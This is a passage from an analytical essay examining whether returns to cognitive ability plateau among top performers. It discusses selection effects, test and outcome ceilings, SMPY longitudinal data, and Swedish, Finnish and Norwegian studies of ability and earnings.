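The measure is even less informative when the groups differ in size. Güllich and colleagues report that children in the top 1% on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. Because there are five times as many top earners, the figure would have been 80% even if every one of those children had become a top earner. It would have been 99.2% if ability had no relation to earnings, and 98.3% if high ability had doubled a child's chances of becoming a top earner. The reported figure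 suggests a weak relation, but it combines two separate datasets and uses salaries from people's mid-30s.

Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that young stars have better odds and say this does not conflict with their findings. It is harder to reconcile with their practical advice that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for finding future world-class performers. In the example above, an academy with 1,000 places would train 180 future senior internationals if it took the junior internationals, and about four if it chose at random from everyone else. Either method would miss most future stars, and other signs of promise might improve on both, but neither point is a reason to ignore early success.

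### Can selection explain the negative correlation?

The evidence for a negative correlation comes from three comparisons of the best adults with others just below them. The review compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 national-class athletes, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, and 15 chess players who had ranked in the world's top three with nine whose best rank was between fourth and tenth. In each case the better adults had performed worse early on. The top-three chess players were rated on average 48 Elo points above the others as adults, but 62 points below them at age 14.

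Soon after the review's publication, the blog post *How to rise to the very top?* asked whether the review had conditioned on a collider, and pointed to the success of short players in the NBA. The researcher Michel Nivard developed the argument with simulations in which early and adult performance correlate positively in the population but negatively within the elite, because people enter the elite on the strength of both. Nivard, quoted in *Selektions bias*, calls the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection." *Science* does not appear to have published a comment on the review, and Güllich and colleagues do not appear to have replied to these criticisms.

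Nivard's explanation requires early performance to affect who enters the sample separately from its effect on adult performance. Pooling child stars with adult stars would meet this condition, and some of the review's critics assumed it had done so. But for the negative correlation, the review compared adults only with other adults. World-class athletes had won an international medal or finished in the top ten as adults, and national-class athletes had finished in a national top ten or played in a premier league. By these definitions, both groups were selected on adult performance alone.

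Selection on adult performance alone does not reverse the association if both measures follow bell curves and are linearly related, because leaving out the weaker adults does not change the others' scores. In Small's simulation, performance still correlated positively with test scores among the top 1% of performers. Güllich and colleagues had already argued, correctly, that range restriction and regression to the mean could not account for a negative association. But they did not discuss collider bias, which can affect even a comparison among adults.

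Dropout can make early success look like a disadvantage among elite adults. Suppose that 200 juniors in a sport could become national-class adults and 20 could become world-class. Sixty of the 200 (30%) and eight of the 20 (40%) are junior stars, so early success is a sign of greater potential. All the stars continue. Among the others, three quarters of those with national-class potential quit because they are neither winning nor improving quickly, but only a quarter of those with world-class potential quit. This leaves 95 national-class adults, 63% of them former junior stars, and 17 world-class adults, 47% of them former stars. The reversal depends on fast improvement keeping juniors with world-class potential in the sport despite a poor start. If three quarters of the non-stars had quit in both groups, 73% of the world-class adults would have been former stars, compared with 63% of the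 national-class adults, and early success would still have looked like an advantage.

A rare advantage can reverse an association even when nobody drops out. Suppose talent adds one point to some people's performance and, very rarely, three points, while heavy practice adds one point to anyone's. An athlete needs two points to be national class and at least three to be world class. Every national-class athlete then has the one-point talent and has practised heavily. World-class athletes all have the three-point talent, and if only half of them practised heavily, they will have practised less on average than national-class athletes, even though practice helps everyone. This could explain why the Olympic hockey champions in Macnamara and colleagues' meta-analysis had practised less than weaker players. It could also explain weaker early performance among the best athletes, if the rare advantage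 appears late, as adult height does.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint, argues that selection alone can make helpful factors look weak or harmful among the best adults, because people can reach the top in more than one way. Its simulations and its longitudinal data from chess and athletics show that these patterns depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection is therefore a credible alternative explanation for the review's result, though not a proven one.

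The criticism probably applies most directly to the scientists. People nominate scientists for a body of work, so a brilliant early paper can make up for a quieter later career, and a nominee who started slowly must have done something remarkable afterwards. The review also tracks citations backwards from the award or nomination, so it may not compare laureates and nominees at the same age.

The chess players qualified on adult rankings alone, but there were only 24. If ratings at age 14 had an SD of 100 points within each group, a gap of 62 points would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The players also belonged to different generations, so their ratings at that age may not be comparable. Viswanathan Anand and Gukesh Dommaraju both ranked in the top ten during the period studied, but Anand turned 14 in 1983 and Gukesh in 2020.

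The athletes provide the strongest evidence, since the groups are large and the difference appears in all types of Olympic sport. Yarrow, in *Assessing Risk Factors for Athletic Excellence*, notes that comparing elite with super-elite athletes resembles a case-control study, in which epidemiologists compare the past habits of people with and without a disease. Such a study works only if both groups come from the same original pool. National-class adults stayed in the sport and succeeded, so they are not a random sample of the juniors who might have become world-class. Yarrow concludes that the study under discussion is best considered exploratory.

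The negative association may well describe adult athletes accurately, but it covers only a narrow range at the top. Güllich and colleagues note that many world-class adults already outperformed most of their peers when young, and that they resemble the adults just below them more than they resemble people who never excelled. The finding therefore does not show that returns to early ability turn negative across the wider population.

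The review's advice on training assumes that varied practice contributes to later success. World-class athletes had practised other sports more than national-class athletes had, by about half an SD, and Nobel laureates had more experience outside their own field than winners of lesser awards, by a similar amount. Güllich and colleagues suggest that variety helps people find the discipline that suits them, makes them better learners, and lowers the risk of injury and burnout. They recommend that young people limit practice in their main discipline and add others. But athletes who switched sports late may have reached the top because they were unusually talented, and the same variety might have held back less talented athletes who then dropped out. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow everyone who starts a sport, including those who quit.

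## Tests and outcomes that stop short of the top

Even a study that follows everyone from the start can find a false plateau if its measurements stop too low. An ability test with a low ceiling groups the very able with the extremely able, which hides any differences between them. A ceiling on the outcome measure flattens the top of the returns curve, even if actual returns keep rising.

### A ceiling on the ability test

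Suppose an IQ test cannot give a score above 130, which is 2 SDs above the mean, and is otherwise free of error. About 2.3% of people get the top score, and their average ability is 2.37 SDs above the mean. If the returns curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, their average outcome is 1.19, slightly above the 1.00 for people whose ability is exactly 2 SDs above the mean. The measured curve ends at 130 without appearing to flatten, and the data contain no information about returns beyond that point.

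Most tests have a softer ceiling. Once people can answer every question, they lose marks only through carelessness, so those who score 58 out of 60 may be as able on average as those who score 60. This makes the test noisier for very able people, which flattens the measured curve at the top. Coarse scales act more like a hard ceiling. For instance, Nordic armies scored conscripts on a nine-point scale, so roughly the most able 4% all got the same top score.

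Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006) explains that able children often reach the ceiling of ordinary school tests. A child with the maximum score in both maths and reading then looks equally good at both, but harder tests usually show a difference. Their *Intellectual Precocity* (2021) describes 563 children in the top 1% who took tests meant for students about four years older. The children's maths and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variance in the kind of creative work they had produced by age 48, such as patents or publications in the humanities, and their spatial scores explained another 7.5%. If the same people had taken those tests at 17 or 18, nearly all would have scored at the top, and their scores would not have shown these differences.

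### A ceiling on the outcome

Now suppose the ability test has no ceiling, but the outcome measure is capped at 1 SD above average. The true outcome rises by an average of 0.5 SD for each SD of ability, and other factors add variation with an SD of 0.87.

| Ability (SDs above average) | True average outcome | Share of people at the cap | Measured average outcome | Measured gain from the row above |
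|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 12% | −0.05 | |
| 1 | 0.50 | 28% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 72% | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 88% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The measured curve shows steadily diminishing returns, although the true gain is 0.5 at every step. More ability raises the measured outcome only for people who are still below the cap, so the measured slope at any ability level is 0.5 times the share of people at that level who are below the cap. Leaving out everyone at the cap shrinks the first three measured gains further, to about 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15, because it removes the most successful people at each level.

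School grades are capped, and so are incomes in surveys whose highest category is "€100,000 or more". *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% as children with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading American science, maths and engineering programmes. By their mid-30s, more of the first group earned at least $100,000, but the difference was not significant for men or women separately. Almost everyone who earned $250,000 or more was in the first group. A survey that stopped at $100,000 would have missed most of the difference between the groups, although that difference isn't a pure return to ability, since the graduate students had already committed themselves to science and engineering.

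### Recovering the slope with a Tobit regression

Economists often deal with capped outcomes by using a Tobit regression, which takes its name from James Tobin, who published the method in 1958. It assumes that everyone has a true outcome,

true outcome = *a* + *b* × ability + scatter

and that the data record either this outcome or the cap, whichever is lower. For any proposed values of *a*, *b* and the SD of the scatter, a computer works out how probable the data would be. For people below the cap, it uses the probability density of their exact outcome. For people at the cap, it uses the probability that their true outcome is at least that high. It then picks the values that make the whole dataset most probable.

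The method works because the share of people at the cap preserves information that the capped average loses. In the table, half of the people with an ability of 2 SDs are at the cap. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the true average for everyone at that ability must equal the cap of 1.00. At 3 SDs, 72% are at the cap. In a bell curve, 72% of cases lie above a point 0.58 SDs below the mean. The scatter has an SD of 0.87, so the true average must be 0.58 × 0.87, or 0.50, above the cap, which makes it 1.50. The same calculation for the other rows recovers the straight line.

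This calculation assumes the scatter is bell-shaped and equally wide at every level of ability. If the scatter at 3 SDs were half as wide, the same 72% would imply a true average of 1.25, and the curve really would be flattening. Researchers can check the shape of the scatter below the cap, but they have to guess what it looks like above it. The standard model also assumes the returns curve is a straight line. A researcher can add a term that lets it bend, but the answer will then depend even more on the assumption that the scatter is bell-shaped.

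A Tobit regression also assumes that outcomes above the cap exist and went unrecorded. If a salesperson could sell 200 machines a month but the factory makes only 100, sales stop at 100. The regression would estimate sales with a bigger factory, while the flat curve correctly shows the return to ability with the current one. The limits that Kording and Marinescu describe, where machines already work as well as physics allows, also apply to the outcomes themselves.

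None of this helps with a capped ability test. The regression requires an uncapped measure of each person's ability, so researchers need a harder test.

### A study designed to avoid both ceilings

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He gave the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to children aged 12 or 13 who had scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. Giving children an exam meant for students four or five years older is called above-level testing, and Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, describe its purpose as "measurement headroom". The children's SAT scores were spread out much like those of high school students, so the exam could distinguish among children who had all scored near the top of the school test.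 Few had studied algebra, so the maths section probably measured their reasoning more than their schooling.

The study follows more than 5,000 people in five cohorts. These three allow the clearest comparison between levels of ability:

| Cohort | People | Years tested | Minimum SAT score | Where they lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2,188 | 1972–1974 | 390 in maths or 370 verbal | Mainly Maryland |
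| Top 0.5% | 778 | 1976–1979 | 500 in maths or 430 verbal | Mid-Atlantic states |
| Top 0.01% | 501 | 1980–1983 | 700 in maths or 630 verbal | Across the United States |

A fourth cohort came from the Midwest in the 1990s, and the fifth consists of the graduate students in the income comparison. Lubinski and Benbow acknowledge that the SAT's maximum of 800 per section is still a ceiling for a few children.

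Lubinski and Benbow argue that apparent thresholds come from badly designed studies, and set four conditions for a fair test of whether differences in ability matter within the top 1%. The ability test must have a high enough ceiling to separate people at that level. The sample must be large. The study must measure several outcomes that are rare or have high ceilings, since talented people succeed in different ways. Enough time must pass for people to develop expertise and achieve something with it.

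To apply these conditions, they divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by combined SAT score. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had achieved considerably more than the bottom quarter, as measured by doctorates, patents, scientific and literary publications, and incomes in the top 5% of the country. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which about 1% of people hold a patent.

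Lubinski and Benbow express the gaps as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Comparisons of whole cohorts give odds ratios of 2.3 for doctorates and 3.1 for patents. In Lubinski and Benbow's 2006 review, 30% of participants who had scored at least 500 on either section earned doctorates, compared with 50% of those who had scored at least 700. The patent figure is calculated from the rates that Kell and Wai reported for the top 1% and the top 0.01%.

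*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* grouped 1,586 SMPY participants by highest degree. Within the bachelor's, master's and doctoral groups, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with the maths score from age 13. This suggests that high scores matter for more than getting people into graduate school. The result is more convincing because collider bias would tend to make ability look less useful among people with the same degree.

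### Why rare outcomes can exaggerate returns

Rare outcomes avoid the ceiling but distort the curve in the opposite direction. The next table uses the same straight returns curve, with a slope of 0.5, and gives the chance that a person's outcome is in the top half or the top 1% of the population.

| Ability (SDs above average) | Chance of an outcome in the top half | Chance of an outcome in the top 1% |
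|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 72% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 96% | 17% |
| 4 | 99% | 35% |

Returns seem to diminish when the outcome is common and to accelerate when it is rare. A rise in patents or doctorates among the most able people is therefore good evidence against a plateau but poor evidence that returns are steep. Suppose patents go to the 1% of people with the highest inventive output, and output rises linearly by only 0.3 SD for each SD of ability. About 6% of people in the top 1% of ability would then hold a patent, as would about 12% of those in the top 0.01%, which is not far from SMPY's 5.4% and 15%.

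Counting people with at least one patent also caps the outcome, because someone with one patent counts as much as someone with dozens. One participant in a similar study at Duke University held 43 patents.

### Results that fit less neatly

In Kell and Wai's figures, fewer people in the top 0.01% cohort than in the top 0.5% cohort had published, perhaps because the top 0.01% cohort was younger. *Who Rises to the Top?* counted that cohort's achievements by age 38, whereas the top 0.5% cohort had reached about 48.

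The Duke study provides a check, because it used the same cutoffs for the top 0.01% and followed 259 people to a similar age. According to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, 37% had earned a doctorate and 9% held a patent by age 40. Lubinski and Benbow report that 39% had published. The last column of the table combines the two samples.

| Outcome | Top 1% (age about 53) | Top 0.5% (about 48) | Top 0.01%, SMPY (38) | Top 0.01%, Duke (40) | Top 0.01%, combined |
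|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 24% | 31% | 44% | 37% | 41% |
| Patent | 5.4% | 12.6% | 15% | 9% | 12% |
| Publication | 21% | 32% | 24% | 39% | 31% |

The two groups in the top 0.01% differ by 15 percentage points in publications. That difference is almost four standard errors and nearly twice the gap that age was supposed to explain. The groups are only two years apart in age, so something else must have a large effect, perhaps the careers people chose or how researchers searched for their publications.

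The doctorate figures also suggest that the counting method matters. When Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues surveyed the SMPY group at an average age of 33.6, about 52% reported a doctorate, including degrees in law and medicine, but the later figure is 44%. People don't lose doctorates, so the later count must have covered different people, used a narrower definition or missed some degrees. If it missed publications at the same rate as doctorates, the true publication figure would be about 28% instead of 24%.

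Age may still explain part of the dip, since ten more years would give some people time to publish for the first time. To find out how much, researchers would need to count each cohort's publications at the same age. The combined samples show a clear rise in doctorates above the top 0.5% but almost no change in patents or publications. They are weaker evidence of continuing returns than SMPY's patent figures alone, but they are not good evidence of a plateau, because the ablest group reached those levels about ten years earlier.

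Career choice can outweigh differences in ability at this level. When Lubinski and colleagues compared the top 0.01% group with graduate students, they found that 14.5% of the group held patents, compared with 26.6% of the students. They had recruited the students from fields where patents are common. Some of the top 0.01% group had qualified on verbal scores alone, but even among those who had qualified in maths, the rate was 19.0%, still significantly below the students' rate.

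One apparent limit on incomes came from a labelling error. In the blog post *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2015), a participant in SMPY was surprised that the top 1% of earners among the married men in one cohort seemed to start at only $400,000, given how many doctors and chief executives were in the sample. The original article had mislabelled the cutoff for the top 10%.

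### Volunteers, opportunity and the lack of an experiment

SMPY's participants were partly self-selected. Schools identified children in the top 3%, but taking the SAT was optional, so the study probably attracted ambitious children and families who knew about such programmes. The cohorts also came from different places and years, so comparisons between them partly reflect differences other than ability.

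Volunteering does not seem to have affected the results much, at least for men. Lubinski and colleagues compare SMPY with two other studies of people in the top 1%: Lewis Terman's, which began in the 1920s, and Project Talent, which tested a random sample of Americans in 1960. The share of men who earned doctorates was 27% in Terman's study, 30% in Project Talent and 28% in SMPY's first two cohorts. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* also reports that findings within the top 1% hold in both random and non-random samples.

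The same comparison shows how much opportunity matters. Only 4% of the women in Terman's study and 5% of those in Project Talent earned doctorates, compared with 24% of the women in SMPY. All three groups were in the top 1%, but the women in SMPY grew up when universities and professions were more open to them. A returns curve therefore describes the returns to ability under particular conditions. Wai and Brown argue that many talented children from poor families still lack the schooling to develop their abilities. A study of volunteers who had access to talent searches may include too few of these children to estimate their returns.

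No experiment can assign people a level of ability, and SMPY offered its participants educational help from the start. Children with higher scores could use it faster. In three weeks at a summer programme, those who had scored at least 500 could complete a full high school course, while those who had scored at least 700 could cover at least twice as much. Lubinski and Benbow cite two 25-year studies in which participants who had moved through school faster later produced more creative work than equally able peers. But families and children had chosen this acceleration, so it may partly reflect ambition. Part of the gap between the top and bottom quarters may therefore come from ambition or extra teaching.

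## Average ability of top earners versus average earnings of the able

A returns curve groups people by ability and shows each group's average income. Grouping the same people by income and showing each group's average ability gives an ability curve, and either curve can flatten while the other keeps rising. People sometimes argue that returns plateau because the most successful people are not exceptionally intelligent, but that observation describes the ability curve.

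### Why top earners are only moderately able

Suppose that ability and income both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.4, and that the returns curve is a straight line. People who are one SD higher on either measure are then, on average, 0.4 SD higher on the other. The top 1% of earners average 2.67 SDs above the mean on income, so they average only 0.4 × 2.67, or 1.07, SDs above the mean on ability, which is an IQ of about 116. About one in eight of these top earners is below average in ability.

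This is regression to the mean, and it occurs even though the example has no plateau. People in the top 1% on ability have about a 9% chance of being in the top 1% of earners, which is nine times the chance for a person picked at random. They are still a small minority of top earners.

A modest average ability among top earners is therefore no evidence that returns to ability flatten. In this example, average ability keeps rising with income, from 0.51 SD at the 90th percentile to 0.66 at the 95th and 0.93 at the 99th. If a study finds that average ability stops rising, the correlation alone cannot explain it.

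### How luck can flatten the ability curve

Luck, meaning everything that affects income apart from ability, can flatten the curve if enormous luck is common enough. Suppose each SD of ability raises average income by €10,000 and luck has an SD of about €23,000, which again gives a correlation of 0.4. If luck follows a bell curve, only about one person in 32,000 has luck more than 4 SDs above average. If it follows the heavy-tailed distribution in the table (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same SD), about one person in 320 does.

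| Income percentile | Average ability if luck follows a bell curve (SDs) | Average ability if luck has heavy tails (SDs) |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 75th | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 90th | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 95th | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 99th | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 99.9th | 1.24 | 0.29 |

The returns curve is the same straight line whether luck follows a bell curve or has heavy tails, with average income rising by €10,000 for every SD of ability. But with heavy-tailed luck, average ability levels off at around the 95th percentile of income and then falls. The top 1% as a whole average 0.47 SD above the mean in ability, compared with 1.07 when luck follows a bell curve. Ability still improves the chance of reaching the top 1%, which is 4.4% for someone 3 SDs above average and 0.9% for someone of average ability.

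People who earn €100,000 more than average illustrate why the curve turns down. Someone of average ability needs €100,000 of luck to earn that much, while someone 2 SDs above average needs €80,000. If luck follows a bell curve, €80,000 of luck is 31 times as likely as €100,000. In the whole population, people of average ability outnumber those at 2 SDs by about 7 to 1, so at this income the abler group is larger by about 4 to 1. If luck has heavy tails, €80,000 is only 2.3 times as likely as €100,000, so at this income people of average ability outnumber the abler group by about 3 to 1.

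A theorem that Bradley Efron proved in 1965 implies that if ability and luck are independent and both have log-concave distributions, average ability cannot fall as their sum rises. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) reviews the theorem. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never bends upwards, which means that its tails thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a version that requires only the luck to be log-concave. Normal and exponential distributions meet this condition, but *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) notes that log-normal and Pareto distributions, which have longer tails, do not. With such heavy tails, average ability can fall but doesn't have to. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) gives examples where the average keeps rising although the variables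 are neither log-concave nor independent.

A long upper tail in incomes isn't enough to flatten the ability curve. If ability and luck multiply income instead of adding to it, and both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, incomes in euros have a long tail. But taking logarithms changes nobody's rank, so average ability still rises with income rank exactly as it does in the bell-curve column. Whether the curve flattens depends on the tails of luck on the scale where ability and luck add together.

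An exponential tail on the logarithmic scale is the boundary case, in which average ability levels off exactly. Top incomes then follow a Pareto distribution, which economists often use to describe them. Suppose that one in eight of the people above any high income earns more than double that income, and that each SD of ability raises income by 40%. Each extra SD of ability then makes any given high income about 2.7 times as likely, however high it is. Weighting a normal distribution of ability by that factor per SD raises its average by 1 SD, so average ability among high earners settles at 1 SD above the population mean, even though the returns curve keeps rising by 40% per SD.

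### The Swedish plateau

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched Swedish men's scores on a compulsory conscription test, taken at 18 or 19, to their average wages over 11 years centred on age 40. Ability rose strongly with wages overall, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at roughly 1 SD above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the groups just below them.

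The sample contained 59,387 men, so the top 1% was about 590 people. The average score of a group that size has a standard error of at most about 0.04 SD. In the bell-curve example, average ability rises by more than 0.4 SD between the 90th and 99th percentiles, so chance does not plausibly explain the plateau, though it could explain a very small dip at the end.

Keuschnigg and colleagues found a similar but less pronounced plateau when they ranked jobs by prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

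Keuschnigg et al. had expected this result, because sociological theories of inequality give a large role to social background and cumulative advantage. In passages that Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* quotes, they argue that elite families' contacts and class advantages help their children into the best-paid jobs. They also argue that an early lucky break can lead to further opportunities, widening the gap between lucky and unlucky people over a career. In words quoted by Fortune (2023), extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability."

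The argument builds on models by Denrell and Liu (2012). In one model, simulated people of varying skill attempt a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely. When this feedback is strong, the people with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. Very skilled people already succeed often, so feedback can't add much to their totals, but it can lift a few moderately skilled people, who are far more numerous, to the top. Differences between fields can have the same effect. *A normative theory of luck* explains that the most successful people probably worked in contexts where early success strongly reinforces itself and early luck can outweigh merit.

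Keuschnigg and colleagues asked whether people in the best-paid jobs are the most able, and an ability curve, which plots average ability at each level of pay, is the right way to find out. Their answer bears directly on whether very high pay reflects greater intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence stops raising pay. If early advantages grow over a career, as they propose, the resulting heavy-tailed luck can flatten the ability curve while the returns curve, which plots average pay at each level of ability, stays straight. So the better their explanation accounts for the plateau, the less reason there is to think that returns diminish.

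Some readers still drew conclusions about the returns curve from the study. Big Think took it to mean that cognitive ability raises earnings but "can only take you so far". The blogger Persistent Ruminator, in *IQ & Income*, saw that the two curves differ, but argued that if an IQ above 115 had a big effect on earnings, the average IQ of high earners should be well above 115. It doesn't have to be. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, the top 1% of earners average 116 even though there is no plateau.

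A real plateau in returns could also flatten the ability curve. Suppose that ability raises income up to 1 SD above average and has no effect beyond that, and that luck follows a bell curve. At ever higher incomes, nearly everyone would have an ability of at least 1 SD, but the ablest would have no further advantage. Average ability would therefore level off near 1.53 SDs, the average among all people above 1 SD. This means researchers cannot tell from the Swedish ability curve whether the returns curve flattens. To find out, they would have to group the same men by test score and compare their average wages.

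### Both curves in Finland and Norway

The economist Marko Terviö did this with Finnish data within weeks of the Swedish publication. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), he matched conscripts' test scores to their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The main analysis covered about 347,000 men born between 1962 and 1974.

The Finnish ability curve closely resembled the Swedish one below the top tenth of earners. In both countries, average scores were roughly flat up to the 40th percentile of earnings and rose from there. But in Finland they kept rising to the top, most steeply at the end. The share of Finnish men with the highest score on the nine-point scale reached 29% in the top percentile of earners. In Sweden that share was flat above the 90th percentile and fell steeply above the 97th.

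In Terviö's data, men's average earnings percentile also kept rising with test score, almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of scores and slightly faster above that. Men in the top percentile of scores were among the top 1% of all wage earners in 11% of the years he observed. Terviö also measured what he calls non-cognitive ability, using a questionnaire about qualities such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. The curves for these scores had much the same shape, although the two kinds of score correlated at only 0.41.

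The Finnish data also contain a real example of the two curves sloping in different directions, at the bottom of the income scale. The lowest earners had higher average scores than those just above them, so the ability curve sloped down there. The returns curve did not, since men with the lowest scores earned the least. Terviö's best guess is that some men's recorded incomes were misleading. For instance, men who worked abroad without officially moving appear in the data as earning almost nothing. A few able men with near-zero recorded incomes are enough to raise the average ability of that small group, but they barely change the average earnings of able men. Rare, enormous luck would have the opposite effect at the top, lowering the average ability of the highest earners while barely changing the returns curve.

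*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) extended the comparison to Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, the results for the two countries were very similar. Men in the top percentile of earnings scored on average 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored about 0.5 SD higher than men in the bottom percentile. Both the ability curve and the returns curve were steepest at the top.

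This is strong evidence against a plateau, but weaker evidence that returns accelerate. In Terviö's note, men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored at about the 60th percentile on average, men at the 90th at about the 68th, and men in the top percentile at about the 80th. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.4 and a straight returns curve, the three figures are 60, 65 and 78. The figures in that example rise faster near the top only because percentiles there are further apart on a bell curve. Terviö also points out that the returns curve bends up more sharply in euros than in percentiles because earnings are skewed.

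Ability also varied less among top earners in Finland than among other men. The middle half of test scores spanned about 1.5 SDs in the lower half of the earnings distribution but only 0.9 SD at the top. In both Finland and Norway, almost no top earners had the lowest scores. If enormous luck had produced most top incomes, top earners would vary widely in ability. In the heavy-tailed example, the SD of ability grows from 0.88 at around the 85th percentile of income to 1.04 near the 99th. So heavy-tailed luck does not seem to dominate top earnings in these two countries, although a ceiling on the test could explain some of the narrowing.

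### What could explain the difference in Sweden?

Terviö looked for differences in the data that might have produced a plateau in Sweden or hidden one in Finland.

| Possible explanation | Terviö's evidence | Could it explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse nine-point test scores | Much finer scores gave almost the same Finnish curve | No |
| Capped wages | The Finnish records were capped, which should flatten the curve at the top | No |
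| Ages and birth years | Using ages 35 to 40, and adding men born up to 1979, changed little | Unlikely |
| Only men with complete earnings records | Limiting the sample to 336,000 such men changed little | Unlikely |
| Men missing from the test data | The tests covered about 85% of men throughout the top half of earners | Unlikely |
| Definition of earnings | Leaving out business income changed little in Finland | Possibly |
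| Motivation during the test | No direct evidence | Possibly |

The cap on wages makes the Finnish result more convincing. Statistics Finland replaced every wage in the top 1% with that group's median for the year, which affected almost 90% of the yearly wages of men in the top percentile. The cap removed much of the information about who earned most within that group, so it could have hidden part of a rise in ability but is very unlikely to have created one.

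Missing test scores seem unlikely to explain the difference between the Finnish and Swedish results. The Finnish army tested conscripts in their first weeks of service, so men who chose civilian service or had a medical exemption have no score. Sweden tested men before service began and covered 94% of them. But the share of Finnish men without a score was about the same at every level in the top half of earnings. The missing men would have to be very different from the tested men, and only in the top tenth, for their absence to turn a plateau into a steep rise.

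Terviö could not rule out a difference in how the countries define earnings. Owners of successful companies can often take dividends or let their shares grow in value instead of paying themselves a salary. If the most able Swedish owners did this, they would drop out of the top wage ranks, and the people left there would be less able on average. Wash Park Prophet (2023), a lawyer's blog, also suggested that wages may stop measuring economic success accurately somewhere in the top tenth. Terviö's check shows only that business income makes little difference in Finland.

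Motivation is harder to check. Low effort makes a test score noisier and probably lower. If Sweden's future top earners cared less about the conscription test than men who went on to earn slightly less, their scores would understate their ability. Terviö considers this plausible because the Swedish test came before service and included men who never served. Low motivation would still have to affect the top tenth of earners far more than the men just below them.

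The main Swedish analysis averaged wages over 11 years centred on age 40, and Terviö chose ages 35 to 45 to match it, so early-career wages do not explain why the results differ. Persistent Ruminator had suggested that age might reconcile them, because the Swedish curves for men 20 years into their careers still appear to rise at the top, while those for men 10 years in are closer to flat.

How men were selected for the Swedish sample may deserve more attention. According to the study's description of its data, quoted by Wash Park Prophet, 670,203 men entered full employment between 1991 and 2003. The final sample included fewer than 9% of them, those who had taken the test in the right years and had a complete 11-year record around age 40. Terviö reproduced the complete-record requirement but not the condition on when men started work, and it isn't obvious why that condition would flatten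 the curve only at the top.

Ability still seems to distinguish people at the top of at least one profession. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) used enlistment scores for more than a million Swedish men and found that chief executives scored higher than the population, with a larger gap at bigger companies. The gap was smaller at family firms, particularly for heirs, which supports Keuschnigg and colleagues' point about family resources. Like the Swedish wage study, this one compares the ability of people at different levels of success, so it cannot show the shape of the returns curve either.

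Terviö called the Swedish difference "a mystery" in his note and could think of no economic mechanism that would cause it in Sweden but not in Finland. The abstract of the 2024 paper describes the difference as marked and offers no explanation. Keuschnigg and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), they had acknowledged that their results covered only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden and might not apply to other countries.

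## Human evidence from samples that reach the extreme

Average earnings in Finland and Norway rise with test scores all the way up to the highest scores. Researchers have also looked for plateaus in grades, job performance, mathematical research, patents and creativity, and have found a plausible one only in creativity.

### Grades and job performance

In *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* (2011), Arneson, Sackett and Beatty tested whether performance keeps rising with ability ("more is better") or stops rising above some threshold ("good enough"). Earlier studies had mostly found a linear relationship, but Arneson and colleagues argued that these studies could not detect a bend at the top. Gladstone and Barrett cite a meta-analysis in which only 5–6% of studies of job performance found a curve. Chance alone would produce about that many, and small studies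 might find no more even if the relationship were curved.

Arneson and colleagues used four large datasets covering 170,286 people in total. The details in the table come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* and NeoAcademic's blog post *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011).

| Dataset | People | Ability measure | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
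| College Board | Over 150,000 students entering 110 colleges in 2006 | SAT | First-year grades |
| Project A | Over 5,000 US soldiers in the late 1980s | Military aptitude test | Job performance |
| Project Talent | High school seniors, from 1960 | Combined test score | College grades |
| National Education Longitudinal Study | Eighth-graders in 1988 | Verbal and maths tests | College grades |

According to NeoAcademic, they first checked that scores did not bunch together at the maximum. They then drew a smooth curve through the average performance at each level of ability, and fitted equations that allow a bend, such as

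performance = *a* + *b* × ability + *c* × ability²

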